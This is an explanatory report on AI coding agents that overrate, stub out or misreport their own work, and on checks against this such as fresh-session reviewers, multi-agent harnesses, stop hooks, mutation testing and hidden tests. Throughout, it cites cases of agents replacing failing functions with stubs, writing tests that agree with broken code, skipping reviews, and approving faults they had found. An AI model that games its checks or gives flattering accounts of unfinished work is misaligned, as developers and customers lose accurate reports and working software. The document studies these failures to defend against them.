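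In *AgentTime* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 overestimated their programs' scores on hidden tests by an average of 20 percentage points. The estimates had little to do with how well the models had done on a particular task. GPT-5.6 Sol gave itself scores in the mid-90s for several runs that had scored below 50 percent. On one task, two models recognised that the work had gone badly but still estimated about 70 percent, when the true scores were 7 and 14.5 percent.

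Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, asked agents how likely they were to succeed before, during and after a task. Some agents predicted a 77 percent success rate but succeeded 22 percent of the time. Predictions made before the task tended to separate successes from failures better than reviews of the finished work, though the difference was not always significant. This is surprising, since an agent knows less before it starts, but it fits the idea that doing the work distorts the agent's judgement. Agents gave the most realistic estimates when they were told to look for bugs.

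Overconfidence alone does not show that agents favour their own work, because they might overrate anybody's code. If so, a separate reviewer would be just as generous. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested this by keeping the code the same and changing only its place in the conversation. Models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI wrote patches (small changes to existing code) for bugs in real projects and rated them for correctness, either in the same response or in the next one. For comparison, a new session rated the same patch when it appeared in the user's message.

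In about 99 percent of pairs, a model in a new session gave a higher rating to a patch that passed the project's tests than to one that failed. This fell to 92 percent when the model rated its patch in the reply after writing it, and to 89 percent when it wrote and rated the patch in the same reply. The ratings of wrong patches rose the most. In another experiment, hidden instructions in the project led a model to write insecure code, and the bias made it five times as likely to approve the patch.

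Telling a model that it had written the patch made little difference, and longer reasoning did not reliably help. The leniency appeared when the patch was in the model's own part of the conversation, and for code it was much weaker when another model had written the patch. Khullar and colleagues say that moving the work to a new session is a fairly easy way to avoid the problem. But their tasks were short, with the relevant files supplied and only one patch to judge, so the 99 percent doesn't show how well a new session would review a whole program.

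### Anthropic's three-agent harness

Rajasekaran first used separate agents for building and judging in web design. One agent built a page, and another opened it in a browser, scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality, and wrote a critique for the next round. A run had 5 to 15 rounds and could take four hours. Rajasekaran gave the judging agent examples with detailed scores so that its own scores would match a person's taste more closely. The scores generally rose from round to round, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a version from the middle of a run to the last one.

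For whole applications, Rajasekaran used three agents. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. Its instructions were to be ambitious about what the program should do but to leave out detailed technical choices, because a mistake there would carry over into all the later code. The generator, which was the builder, wrote the program in stages called sprints, taking one feature at a time. The evaluator tested the result. The agents communicated by writing files for one another, and each sprint went as follows:

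1. The generator proposed what it would build and how to verify that it worked.
2. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. Rajasekaran calls this agreement a sprint contract.
3. The generator wrote the code and checked its own work.
4. The evaluator opened the running program in a browser and clicked through it as a user would. It also tested the server and looked at what the program had stored in its database.
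5. The evaluator graded the sprint for product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. Each grade had a minimum. If any fell below it, the sprint failed and the generator received a detailed account of the faults.

The contract was necessary because the planner's specification was too general to test. The contract let the evaluator reject a weak check, such as one that looks only for a success message, before any code existed.

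### The game maker

Rajasekaran asked for a program for making retro video games, with a level editor, an editor for drawing the characters, rules for how the characters behave and a mode for playing the result. Claude Opus 4.5 built it once as a lone agent and once in the harness:

| | Lone agent | Harness |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Plan | None beyond the one-sentence request | 16 features in ten sprints |
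| Play mode | Characters did not respond to input | Playable, with some faults |

The harness cost over 20 times as much, but Rajasekaran could play the game in its version. The character sometimes overlapped with a platform after jumping onto it, and one level had a wall too high to get past. The program still gave no hint that users should create characters before filling a level.

The contract for the level editor's sprint alone had 27 criteria. The evaluator's reports were specific enough for the generator to act on without further investigation. *Harness design for long-running application development* gives three examples of failed criteria:

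| Criterion in the contract | What the evaluator found |
|---|---|
| Dragging the mouse fills a rectangle with the selected tile | The tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended. A function for filling the rectangle existed, but releasing the mouse did not trigger it properly. |
| The user can select and delete the points where characters appear | The delete key worked only if the program had recorded two selections, and a click recorded only one. |
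| Other programs can change the order of animation frames | The server tried to read the word "reorder" as a frame number and returned an error. |

In all three cases the code for the feature existed, so a search for TODO comments would have found nothing. The generator had also reviewed its own work before handing it over and missed these faults.

The comparison between the two builds is weaker evidence. Rajasekaran ran each set-up once with this request, and the harness also had a planner, a much longer specification and far more computing time. A lone agent with the same specification and $200 to spend might have repaired the play mode too. The person who designed the harness also judged the results.

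### The music program

The second build was the browser-based music production program that Claude Opus 4.6 made. Rajasekaran had dropped the sprints by then, so the evaluator tested the whole program after each round of building. The run took just under four hours:

| Phase | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 4.7 minutes | $0.46 |
| First build | 2 hours 7 minutes | $71.08 |
| First evaluation | 8.8 minutes | $3.24 |
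| Second build | 1 hour 2 minutes | $36.89 |
| Second evaluation | 6.8 minutes | $3.09 |
| Third build | 10.9 minutes | $5.88 |
| Third evaluation | 9.6 minutes | $4.06 |
| Total | 3 hours 50 minutes | $124.70 |

The three evaluations together cost $10.39, about 8 percent of the total. The two builds that followed an evaluation cost $42.77, so most of the cost of review came from fixing the problems the evaluator found.

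In the first evaluation, the evaluator praised the design and the server code but failed the program on completeness. Users could not drag clips, and the program had no knobs or drum pads for the instruments and no graphical editors for the sound effects. After the second build, the evaluator reported that audio recording was "still stub-only", that users could not split a clip or change its length by dragging its edge, and that the effects had numeric sliders instead of graphs.

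The finished program had a working mixer, playback controls and a view for arranging a song, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music with it by typing requests to its built-in agent. The evaluator was less useful for judging musical quality because Claude cannot hear.

### The evaluator that approved faults it had found

Adding a second agent was not enough. In early runs, Rajasekaran watched the evaluator find real faults, reason its way to deciding they were not serious, and approve the work anyway. It also tested superficially, so it missed subtler bugs. According to Anthropic's post, Claude without further adjustment is "a poor QA agent" (QA, or quality assurance, means testing software before release).

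To correct this, Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for places where its judgement differed from a person's and rewrote its instructions accordingly. The grades seemed reasonable only after several rounds. Even then the evaluator missed small layout problems and bugs in features several layers deep in the program.

Separating the evaluator from the builder doesn't remove the leniency, because the evaluator is also a language model and tends to be generous to the output of language models. Rajasekaran claims that a developer can make a separate evaluator sceptical far more easily than they can make a builder sceptical of its own work, and that the builder then has specific criticism to work on.

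### A review session on code

Developers can separate building from judging without a three-agent harness. A second session and a written instruction are enough. *Cross-Model Adversarial Review* (2026), skills.sh's *Adversarial Review* and a tutorial on freeCodeCamp describe similar procedures, which for the refund feature would combine as follows:

1. The builder finishes the change and runs the tests.
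2. The developer, or a script, starts a new session for the reviewer without the builder's conversation.
3. The reviewer receives the specification and the diff (the added and removed lines). It may receive the tests as well.
4. The reviewer lists every requirement that the code does not meet, with the file and line, and ends with a verdict of PASS or FAIL.
5. After a FAIL, the builder repairs the code and runs the tests again.
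6. A new reviewer examines the whole change, not just the repair.
7. If the code still fails after three rounds, a person decides what to do.

The instruction for the reviewer might read:

```
Check change.diff against refund-spec.md. You did not write
this code. Assume that it is wrong and look for proof.
You may read other files in the project but not edit them.
```

The reviewer goes through the specification one requirement at a time. If the code meets the requirement, the reviewer gives the file and line that implement it. If the requirement is missing, partly built or a stub, the reviewer gives the file and line and says what would happen to a customer. A comment, a success message or a passing test that never reaches the payment provider is not evidence.

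Ignore style and naming. Do not invent faults.
End with PASS if the code meets every requirement.
Otherwise end with FAIL.
```

Faced with the stub, a good reviewer would return something like this:

```
refunds.py:2  Not met: "The customer receives the money."
              refund() returns "ok" without contacting the
              provider. The customer would get nothing.
refunds.py:1  Not met: "A manager approves refunds above
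              500 euros." No code checks the amount.
FAIL
```

A reviewer needs the specification to find unfinished work. skills.sh deliberately withholds feature documents from its reviewer because the reviewer judges the quality of the code, not its completeness. Such a reviewer might still object to a function that always returns "ok", but it could not check for the 500-euro rule. Anthropic's course on code review gives a similar example from an insurer's website. A new panel fetched a customer's claim data every time the page redrew, although the plan called for storing the data because an older system could handle only 50 requests a second. A reviewer with only the diff would have had no reason to object.

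A diff also leaves out the code that the builder forgot to change. For the shop's currency feature, it would show the eight prices that the agent updated but not the other four. The sample instruction therefore lets the reviewer read the rest of the project.

Each round needs a new reviewer because the old one still has its findings in its context and may check only whether the builder fixed those faults, overlooking the rest of the specification. freeCodeCamp's tutorial justifies the limit of three rounds by experience, without giving figures. It says the first round finds major faults, the second subtler ones and the third unusual cases, while a fourth finds almost nothing new.

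The builder should not be able to skip the review or approve its own work. A freeCodeCamp tutorial reports that in Superpowers, a set of instructions for coding agents, the instruction to review is part of the working agent's own context, and the agent often skips the review to save tokens. In Claude Forge, the tutorial's own system, a coordinating agent starts the next stage only after the reviewer approves, and the reviewer may write only to a feedback file. But the coordinator is also a Claude session, so it could ignore its instructions too, as the main agents in Abdo and Brom's projects sometimes did.

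### False alarms and final approval

A reviewer told to find faults will usually report some even when the work is sound. Anthropic's guide to Claude Code warns that if a builder acts on every finding, it adds unnecessary layers, defensive code and tests for situations that cannot occur. The guide advises developers to ask the reviewer only for gaps that affect correctness or the stated requirements. The sample policy in Anthropic's course also limits the reviewer to five minor remarks per review.

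Another precaution is to check the reviewers' findings. In Anthropic's paid review service, several agents look for different kinds of fault at the same time, and a further step tests each suspected fault against what the code does.

skills.sh leaves this check to the agent that wrote the code. It may reject a finding that is wrong or that conflicts with an earlier decision, as long as it notes the reason. This is sensible up to a point, because the reviewer doesn't know what the user said during the build. But it returns part of the judging to the builder, which could dismiss the missing payment as something for a later stage. For a feature that handles money, a person should read the list of rejected findings.

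Anthropic's course also keeps the final approval with a person. Its reviewer's findings neither approve nor block a change. A GitHub rule requiring one approval for every change may not ensure that a person looks at it, because GitHub can count an approval from an automated account. The course recommends naming people as owners of every part of the code, requiring their approval, and keeping their passwords and keys away from the agents.

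### Adversarial review on a large project

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes the method on a much larger scale. Bun runs JavaScript code, and its creator, Sumner, works at Anthropic, which owns it. Over 11 days, Claude translated about 535,000 lines of code from Zig into Rust. For each piece of work, one agent wrote the code, at least two others reviewed it in separate context windows, and another applied the corrections. The reviewers saw only the diff and were told to assume that the code was wrong.

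In one fault they caught, the new code released a piece of memory that another part of the program was still using and would later have released again. The code compiled and looked plausible.

When Sumner asked for all the packages to compile, Claude took this to mean that it could replace the functions that caused errors with stubs. It also began writing long comments to defend its workarounds. Sumner told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph of justification, and a few hours later the problem had stopped.

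This shows that reviewers can enforce a rule against stubs across a huge amount of code. But each package already had two reviewers, and a person still had to read the output to find the problem. Bun also had a large test suite that did not depend on the language Bun was written in, so review was not the only safeguard.

### Reasons for a fresh session

The usual argument for reviewing in a fresh session is that, by the end of a build, the builder's context holds its reasons for each shortcut and its earlier statements that the work was going well. If the shop's agent decided an hour ago to "connect the provider later", a review in the same session starts from that decision. A new session has only the requirement and a function that doesn't meet it. UT Austin's teaching slides note that the new context is "not automatically smarter" and is useful because it is independent.

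In *Cross-Context Review*, Song (2026) adds that a fresh reviewer has much less to read. A build can fill more than 50,000 tokens, while the finished work is typically 5,000 or less. Song also cites research on 14 open models that often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected the same errors when they came from an outside source. In Song's own experiment, a fresh session found more planted errors than a second review in the same session, but the results do not establish that it works better than a single self-review.

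Like an agent after a context reset, a reviewer in a fresh session has no access to requirements that nobody wrote down, so the review works best when somebody has first put the requirements into a specification.

### Reasons for a different model

Some developers want a different model to do the review. *Cross-Model Adversarial Review* argues that a model that justified a shortcut while building will justify it again while reviewing, even in a new session. It recommends a reviewer with different training data, such as Claude for code written by Codex. It allows the same model to review small factual changes, formatting and documentation, but not code that handles logins, data or public interfaces.

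OpenAI has turned this arrangement into a product. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches a Codex plugin that runs inside Anthropic's Claude Code* describes an "adversarial review" command that challenges weaknesses and design decisions. Users can also switch on a "Review Gate", which stops Claude Code from finalising a change until Codex has reviewed it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in these reviews because they run on its systems.

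Whether the reviewer must be a different model probably depends on the fault. If the builder is lenient because its work is in the conversation, a fresh session of the same model should help, as it did in the experiment by Khullar and colleagues. Rajasekaran and Sumner both used Claude to review Claude, and it found stubs and serious bugs. Noticing that `refund` never contacts the provider takes no special knowledge.

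A misconception shared by the builder and the reviewer is harder to catch. If the builder confuses euros with cents, as in the faulty refund plan, a new session of the same model may do so too and approve the code. A model from another company may have learned the correct format, though it could also have learned the same mistake from similar training data.

### Reviewers that leave their own work unfinished

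A reviewer can also stop early and report that it has finished, as the agents reviewing files for Smyth and colleagues often did. The agents covered more of the files when the researchers required them to divide the work among helper agents, but a large majority of the incomplete reviews were still misleading.

A PASS can therefore be a false completion claim too. The sample instruction guards against this by having the reviewer cite the file and line that meet each requirement. If the reviewer passes the refund feature, a developer can open the cited line and see whether it sends a request to the payment provider.

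## The view that only checks that run can be trusted

A reviewer's PASS is still a model's opinion. Some engineers therefore want neither the builder nor the reviewer to decide when work is done. They consider software finished when a computer has run a fixed set of checks on it and every check has passed.

Their main argument is that persuasion can't change the result of a check that runs. Rajasekaran's evaluator found real faults, then convinced itself to approve the work anyway. A test that checks the payment provider's records for 20 euros fails on the refund stub every time, whatever the builder writes in its report.

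The programmer Simon Willison quotes a team that holds an extreme form of this view. Its agents work from specifications and scenarios, and one of its rules is "Code must not be reviewed by humans". Sion and April (2026) defend a milder version in *Who Verifies the Builder?*: a builder's own tests should never count as evidence by themselves, and a person should decide whether to release the software.

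In practice, developers combine several kinds of check, from quick searches of the code to tests of the whole program, and each kind catches different stubs.

### Placeholder scans

The cheapest check, a text search for words such as TODO, finds the refund stub only while its comment remains.

A syntax scan examines the structure of the code instead. A function that never uses its inputs probably isn't doing its job, and this short script lists such functions:

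```python
import ast

for node in ast.walk(ast.parse(open("shop.py").read())):
    if isinstance(node, ast.FunctionDef):
        used = {n.id for n in ast.walk(node)
                if isinstance(n, ast.Name)}
        for arg in node.args.args:
            if arg.arg not in used:
                print(node.name, "never uses", arg.arg)
```

The script reports that `refund` uses neither `order` nor `amount`, whether or not the comment is there. It also catches the invoice export, the invented orders and `is_refundable`. It misses the dead button, which isn't Python code, and the four old prices, which are in ordinary working code.

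The script would also flag `is_refundable` in a shop that gives refunds on everything, so somebody has to sort out the false alarms. And an agent can get past the script without meaning to. If `refund` logs the order and the amount before it returns "ok", it uses both inputs but doesn't refund the customer.

### Compilers and type checkers

A compiler or type checker confirms that the parts of a program fit together. It catches a page that calls a function nobody has written, or code that gives text to a function that needs a number. The refund stub passes this check because it is valid Python and "ok" is valid text.

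A stricter declaration makes this check more useful. Suppose the specification requires `refund` to return the provider's receipt:

```python
def refund(order: Order, amount: Decimal) -> Receipt:
    return "ok"
```

A type checker now rejects the function because a piece of text is not a `Receipt`. But an agent could satisfy the checker by inventing a receipt. Sumner's project showed how easily this happens when compiling becomes the goal. Claude replaced functions that caused errors with stubs.

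### Unit, integration and end-to-end tests

The unit test from the beginning, which expects `refund` to return "ok", passes on the stub. A better unit test replaces the payment provider with a stand-in that records every request:

```python
def test_refund_sends_request(fake_provider):
    refund(order, 20)
    assert fake_provider.requests == [(order.payment_id, 20)]
```

The stub fails this test because the list of requests is empty. But the stand-in accepts whatever its author believed the provider accepts, so a builder that confuses euros with cents, as in the faulty refund plan, would still pass.

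An integration test against the provider's test system catches this mistake if the test reads the amount back from the provider's records. The test needs a working account and a password, and an agent that has neither may write a stand-in and test against that. *Ten Simple Rules for AI-Assisted Coding in Science* (2025) warns that agents may produce placeholder data or mock implementations that satisfy a test without checking any real logic.

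An integration test calls `refund` directly, so it can pass even when the button on the page does nothing. Only an end-to-end test presses the button, and a script then compares the provider's records with a fixed amount. Rajasekaran's evaluator also clicked through the program, but it used a model to judge the results.

The table shows which of four faults each check would catch if that fault were the only one:

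| Check | Stub with its TODO | Stub without the TODO | Button connected to nothing | 20 cents sent instead of 20 euros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scan for unused inputs | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Type checker | Only if `refund` must return a receipt | Only if `refund` must return a receipt | No | No |
| Unit test that expects "ok" | No | No | No | No |
| Unit test with a stand-in provider | Yes | Yes | No | Only if the test expects cents |
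| Integration test that reads the provider's records | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| End-to-end test that reads the provider's records | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The other checks are still necessary, although the last row may suggest otherwise. End-to-end tests are slow, they break when somebody redesigns a page, and a failure doesn't show which line is at fault. They also follow only scripted paths, so a test of the refund page would never visit the four pages with the old prices.

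### Stop hooks and merge rules

A failed test doesn't stop an agent from reporting success. For that, the harness has to run the tests itself and act on the result. Anthropic's *Hooks reference* describes hooks as commands or other actions that run automatically at set points in Claude Code's work. A stop hook runs when the agent is about to finish. According to *Use the Stop hook to drive Claude toward a terminal condition*, the most common kind runs the tests and, if any fail, sends the agent back to work with the output. A simple one could look like this:

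```bash
#!/bin/bash
if ! pytest tests > test.log 2>&1; then
    tail -n 20 test.log >&2
    exit 2
fi
```

The number in the fourth line is an exit code, which a program returns when it ends. Zero means success. *Hook Stdout Schema Reference* explains that only code 2 prevents Claude from stopping. A hook that crashes therefore lets the agent finish. A hook that passes on the exit code from pytest, a common program for running Python tests, also lets the agent finish when a test fails, because pytest then returns 1.

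A stop hook can also keep an agent running forever on a test it cannot pass. Anthropic gives the hook's script a value called `stop_hook_active` so that the script can prevent this, and newer versions of Claude Code end the turn with a warning after the hook blocks the agent from stopping about eight times in a row. An agent with a stop hook can therefore still stop with its work unfinished.

A merge rule provides a second barrier. The project's hosting service runs the tests on its own computers and blocks the change from the main version until they pass. The agent can still claim to be done, but if the refund stub fails the tests, it won't reach the shop's customers. The hook and the merge rule catch only what the tests catch, so with only the weak unit test, both would let the stub through.

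### Tests that agree with broken code

In many projects the agent that writes the code also writes the tests. In *The Agentic Harness Problem*, the programmer Eric Mann describes how this went wrong. Mann gave a team of agents a detailed specification for an animated program about threshold signatures, in which several parties each hold part of a key and none can sign a message alone.

The agents finished quickly. The opening scenes and a bonus section comparing two signing methods looked good. But scenes 5 to 11, which were supposed to show the signing itself, were placeholders. Two later scenes were complete, but users would not have seen them because the main program displayed placeholders instead.

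The signing function was also wrong because it used only one party's key, which defeated the purpose of the scheme. A comment in the code described this as "simplified signing for demonstration". All the tests passed because the agents had written them "against the broken behavior". The tests checked the signature against that one party's key instead of the combined key.

Mann blames the process more than the agents. Nobody had checked that any agent was assigned the central scenes, and each test covered one component in isolation. Under Mann's new rules, a stage isn't complete until every scene has a real implementation, the program compiles, the tests pass and a trial run doesn't crash. The specification now contains statements that a test can check, such as "The signature must verify against the combined public key." A final audit confirms that no placeholders remain. Mann gives no results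 from a later project, but the first such audit would have found the seven missing scenes.

In *RepoClean*, Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) put obsolete code back into open-source Python projects and asked agents to remove it without damaging anything else. In one project, the model Kimi K3 deleted a method that the program still needed, then wrote a test that checked only whether the method was gone. That test passed, but one of the project's own tests, which had passed before the deletion, failed when it tried to call the method.

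The agent's test showed that the agent had done what it intended, but what it intended was wrong. Partial success can also hide this kind of damage. Across seven models, 115 runs broke a test file that had been passing, and 72 of those also fixed at least one that had been failing.

*The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) calls the general problem "circular validation" and cites a finding that 10 percent of practitioners hand quality checks back to the same AI. A user report on the Cursor coding tool's forum, *Coding behavioral anti-patterns observed from composer2.5 implementation work*, describes a similar pattern in several projects. When the required result was hard to prove, the agent produced something easier to show, and all the tests passed.

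Many of the files that agents call tests also check very little. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*, analysed 5,000 runs in which agents repaired reported bugs. All five models they compared wrote more print commands in their test files than assertions, the statements that can fail. In the tasks it solved, Claude Opus 4.5 averaged about 20 print commands and 5 assertions. For the refund stub, `print(refund(order, 20))` displays "ok" and the agent has to decide what that means, so the check again depends on the model's opinion.

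More tests of this kind did not lead to more solved tasks. GPT-5.2 wrote new test files in 2.4 percent of its runs and solved 71.8 percent of the tasks, while Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them in 97.6 percent and solved 63.4 percent. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to write tests, it solved the same number of tasks, 359 of 500, and used more tokens. The tasks were repairs to projects that already had tests, so the result may not apply to a new program that has none.

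### Test runs that test nothing

A test can also appear to pass without running. *When Instruction Files Go Stale* (Mehtiyev, Tadesse and colleagues, 2026) examined what agents do when a project's standing instructions are out of date. One of its three cases was pyflow, a tool for analysing Python programs. Pyflow's instruction file told agents to test part of the program with `pytest tests/ifds`, but the developers had moved those tests to another folder in July 2026.

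The researchers planted bugs in pyflow and had Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 fix them, 80 times in all with the outdated instruction. In 64 of these runs, at least one test command ran no tests, and Claude Code did not mark any of these commands as an error. The agents had shortened the output with a second command:

```
pytest tests/ifds | tail -20
```

Here pytest fails because the folder doesn't exist, and `tail` then prints the last lines of the error message. The shell normally reports only the result of the last command in such a chain. Since `tail` succeeded, the whole chain counts as a success.

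In 19 of Sonnet's 40 runs, the first check after the repair was one of these empty test runs. The empty runs did little harm in this experiment. The agents usually noticed the message and found the right folder within a few steps, and they fixed the bug in 79 of the 80 runs. Sonnet needed about two extra tool calls per run. But no agent corrected the instruction file, so the same problem would occur in the next session.

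The bugs were small, and the agents could read the message that no tests had run. A script that checks only the exit code would not detect this. The sample stop hook above avoids the problem because it saves the output to a file before shortening it. A stricter hook would also count the tests and reject a run with fewer than the last one.

Tests can also fail correct code. After their experiment, Sion and April found that their own software had been running some tests incorrectly, which made those tests fail on every program. This error accounted for 282 of the 323 tests they had first counted as invalid. A builder that received these failures had pointed out the error and left its working code alone.

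### Mutation testing

One way to find out whether tests can detect anything is to break the program on purpose. *Test vs Mutant* (2026) defines mutation testing as putting artificial faults, called mutants, into a program and checking whether the tests detect them. A test kills a mutant if it passes on the original program and fails on the altered one. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen (2026), in *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?*, use this formula for the basic score:

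```
mutation score = killed mutants / all mutants
```

Suppose that the shop now has a working refund function:

```python
def refund(order, amount):
    if order.refunded + amount > order.total:
        raise ValueError("refund too large")
    provider.send(order.payment_id, amount * 100)
    order.refunded += amount
    return "ok"
```

A tool makes five mutants, each with one change. The tests use an order of 49.90 euros:

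| Mutant | Test that kills it |
|---|---|
| Remove the check on the total | After a refund of 20 euros, a refund of 30 must fail |
| Remove the request to the provider | The provider's records must show 20 euros |
| Send `amount` instead of `amount * 100` | The provider's records must show 20 euros |
| Do not add the amount to `order.refunded` | After a refund of 20 euros, a refund of 30 must fail |
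| Change `>` to `>=` | None |

A test that only expects "ok" after a 20-euro refund kills none of the five mutants, so it scores 0 percent. But it runs four of the function's five statements, so its test coverage, which usually means the share of code that the tests run, is 80 percent. Adding the test of the provider's records kills two mutants and raises the score to 40 percent. Adding the test of the second refund raises the score to 80 percent. The surviving mutant uses `>=`, which would stop staff from refunding the full 49.90 euros, and no test tries to refund that amount.

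Mutation testing works much less well on the stub. Its only working line is `return "ok"`, which a tool might change to `return ""`. The weak test fails on this change, which kills the only mutant and gives a score of 100 percent. The score measures how well the tests protect existing code, so it doesn't reflect the missing call to the provider.

Zhao, Zhou and Cohen also point out that mutation testing requires tests that pass on the original program, so it would have to exclude the tests that expose a bug already there. Their experiment covered more than 100,000 tests by 11 models for methods from real Java projects. When the models wrote tests from correct code, those with higher mutation scores also found more real bugs (correlation 0.86). Among the test suites of any one model, the relationship was weak. The score is therefore better for comparing models than for deciding whether one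 agent's refund feature is finished.

### Tests written before the code

If seeing the code biases the tests, an agent can write the tests before the code. Zhao, Zhou and Cohen give an example of this bias. A Java method should have treated two texts as equal even when the program stored them in different forms, but a bug made it treat them as unequal. A model that saw the correct method wrote a test expecting the texts to be equal, but when the same model saw the faulty method, it wrote a test expecting them to be unequal.

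Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) measured the effect in *On the risk of coding before testing*, using five models and short programming problems. They collected faulty solutions, leaving out those with easily detected faults. In one set-up, a model wrote tests in the same conversation as the faulty code. In the other, a model in a new session wrote tests from the task description alone. The tests written from the description detected 25 percent of the faults, compared with about 14 percent for the tests written after the code.

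All five models wrote better tests without seeing the code, and asking them to reason step by step or verify their tests did not remove the difference. Coverage did not explain it either, since both kinds of tests ran nearly all of the code. Once a model could see the code, also giving it the description had little effect. Tests written without the code still missed three quarters of the faults. The researchers had chosen difficult faults and used mostly small models, so such tests may catch a larger share in ordinary work.

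Simply telling an agent to write tests first may not help. *TDAD* (Alonso, Yovine and Braberman, 2026) tested this with two fairly small Qwen models on real software projects. With no special instructions, the agents broke previously passing tests at a rate of 6.08 percent. General instructions to write tests first raised this regression rate to 9.94 percent. A tool that showed the agents which existing tests depended on the code they were changing lowered it to 1.82 percent. Regressions are different from missing features, but the result suggests that agents benefit more from knowing which tests matter than from being told to follow a procedure.

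A harness can also run the new tests before the agent writes any code and confirm that they fail. If a test already passes, it cannot be testing the new feature. This check catches some empty tests, but it misses the weak refund test, which fails while `refund` doesn't exist and passes as soon as the agent writes the stub.

### Tests the builder cannot see or edit

Hiding the tests from the coding agent almost eliminated cheating in *ImpossibleBench*. Hidden tests also reveal gaps in the work that don't come from cheating. In *SpecBench*, Zhao and colleagues found that visible tests became less informative as programs grew. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap between visible and hidden test scores grew by about 27 percentage points for every tenfold increase in the size of the reference program.

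The simplest protection is to keep a clean copy of the tests outside the agent's folder and use it for the final check. Mehtiyev and colleagues did this by restoring the original test files before they graded repairs. But an agent that learns nothing from the hidden tests can't correct its mistakes.

Sion and April propose a compromise. A separate agent, the verifier, writes tests from the specification before it sees any code. It then reads the finished program, without permission to change it, and adds more tests. If a test fails, the builder receives the input, the program's response and the requirement it violated, but not the test itself. For the refund stub, the builder would learn that the provider had no record of a 20-euro refund.

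They tried this on three small Python services with ten requirements each, five times per service. Claude Sonnet 5.5 was both builder and verifier, in separate sessions. Its programs passed every hidden test in all 15 runs, so the researchers planted 46 faults to compare the builder's tests with the verifier's. The builder's tests detected 85.1 percent of the faults and the verifier's detected 95.4 percent.

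The builder's tests missed some possible faults in features it had built correctly. In one service, protection against double payments had to keep working when the same user logged in again. The builder got this right every time but never tested it, so a later change could have broken it unnoticed. Its tests had a median mutation score of 95.2 percent, so even tests with a high score can have such gaps.

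The builder left no work unfinished, so the experiment provides little direct evidence about that problem. But even after the researchers corrected their software, a rule requiring every verifier test to pass would have blocked a correct program in 8 of 15 runs. Only 0.7 percent of the verifier's tests were wrong, but a single wrong test is enough to block a release. Most of the wrong tests checked for behavior the specification had left open, such as accepting passwords with unusual characters. Sion and April therefore want a person to see which tests the builder disputes and why.

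### Requirements that nobody wrote down

Tests compare a program with what somebody thought to specify. If the shop's owner never mentions that a manager must approve refunds above 500 euros, no test will cover that rule, and a feature that omits it will still pass. Yuan and colleagues caution that passing all of a project's tests doesn't show that the program works in situations no test covers. Better acceptance criteria reduce this problem, but running more checks does not.

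Writing tests from the specification can reveal some missing requirements. Somebody who has to write down the correct result for a refund of exactly 500 euros will notice that the specification doesn't give one. In Sion and April's experiment, the verifier raised at least one open question in 91.1 percent of its runs when it wrote tests before seeing the code. For instance, it asked how a search should treat capital letters in other alphabets. But one service stored private documents that only their owners could read, and no verifier asked whether an administrator should be able to read them too.

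## The view that better models will make these practices unnecessary

Loops, handoffs, plans, reviewers and layers of tests take time and money, and developers use them because current models leave gaps in their work. Some engineers expect better models to close most of those gaps, so they think a developer may do better to wait a few months for the next model than to build an elaborate harness around the current one.

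The general trend supports this view. Tang and colleagues found fewer complaints per message in April 2026 than in early 2025, although a growing share of those complaints were about misreporting. Anthropic has also removed parts of its harnesses because newer models no longer needed them.

### Harness parts that Anthropic removed

Every component of a harness, according to Anthropic's post on its three-agent harness, "encodes an assumption about what the model can't do on its own". The assumption may be wrong from the start, or a new model may make it wrong. Anthropic's harnesses for long builds contained several:

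| Part | Assumed weakness | What Rajasekaran did with newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | The model stops early as its context window fills | Dropped them with Opus 4.5 |
| Sprints | The model loses track of a long build | Dropped them with Opus 4.6 |
| Evaluator | The model overlooks its own faults | Kept it, but no longer had it test every sprint |
| Planner | The model starts coding too soon and builds too little | Kept it |

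Rajasekaran first tried to cut the harness back all at once, but the results got worse and it was hard to tell which parts had mattered. Removing one part at a time made this clearer. Without the planner, for example, the builder started work straight from the short request and produced a program with fewer features.

The evaluator's value depended on the task. The builds were close to the limit of what Opus 4.5 could do alone, so the evaluator found important faults throughout. Opus 4.6 handled many of the same tasks reliably, so the evaluator only added time and cost to those. It still helped with the harder parts. For example, it found that the music program's record button captured no sound.

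The same engineer saw these parts lose their value within several months, which supports the view well. But the evidence is one person's judgement of a few long builds, with no failure rate measured before and after each part was removed. Anthropic has since replaced both models, so more of the harness may now be unnecessary.

Anthropic plans for such changes by keeping the harness in its Managed Agents service separate from the session record and the environment where the code runs, so its engineers can replace one without rebuilding the others. The first version ran everything in a single environment because earlier models couldn't manage several, but with later models that arrangement became the limitation.

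A harness part can also do harm, as the countdown of remaining tokens sometimes does with Fable 5.

### The argument against human code review

In June 2026 Monperrus, a researcher at KTH in Stockholm, argued that agents should take over nearly all code review from people. Developers at large companies spend 10 to 15 percent of their working hours on review, and a change often waits more than a day for a response. Agents respond much faster and can read the whole project, its tests and its history, while a person usually reads only the diff. Monperrus says agents also serve the other purposes of review, such as keeping the style consistent and explaining changes to the team.

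Monperrus considers it a dead end to have people review all the code that agents write, because agents produce plausible code faster than people can check it. The review queue grows, and reviewers under pressure approve whatever looks right and passes the tests. Several practitioners interviewed by Felder and colleagues treated plans much the same way.

Under Monperrus's proposal, most changes would need only an automatic sign-off based on test coverage, security scans and an agent's review. A person would still decide on high-risk changes, new architecture and regulated code that someone must be legally responsible for. The refund feature might well count as high-risk because it pays out money.

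The proposal therefore keeps the reviews but removes people from most of them. Monperrus wants an independent agent to check the code, and suggests requiring agreement among several agents, possibly based on different models. A developer who followed this advice would run more review sessions.

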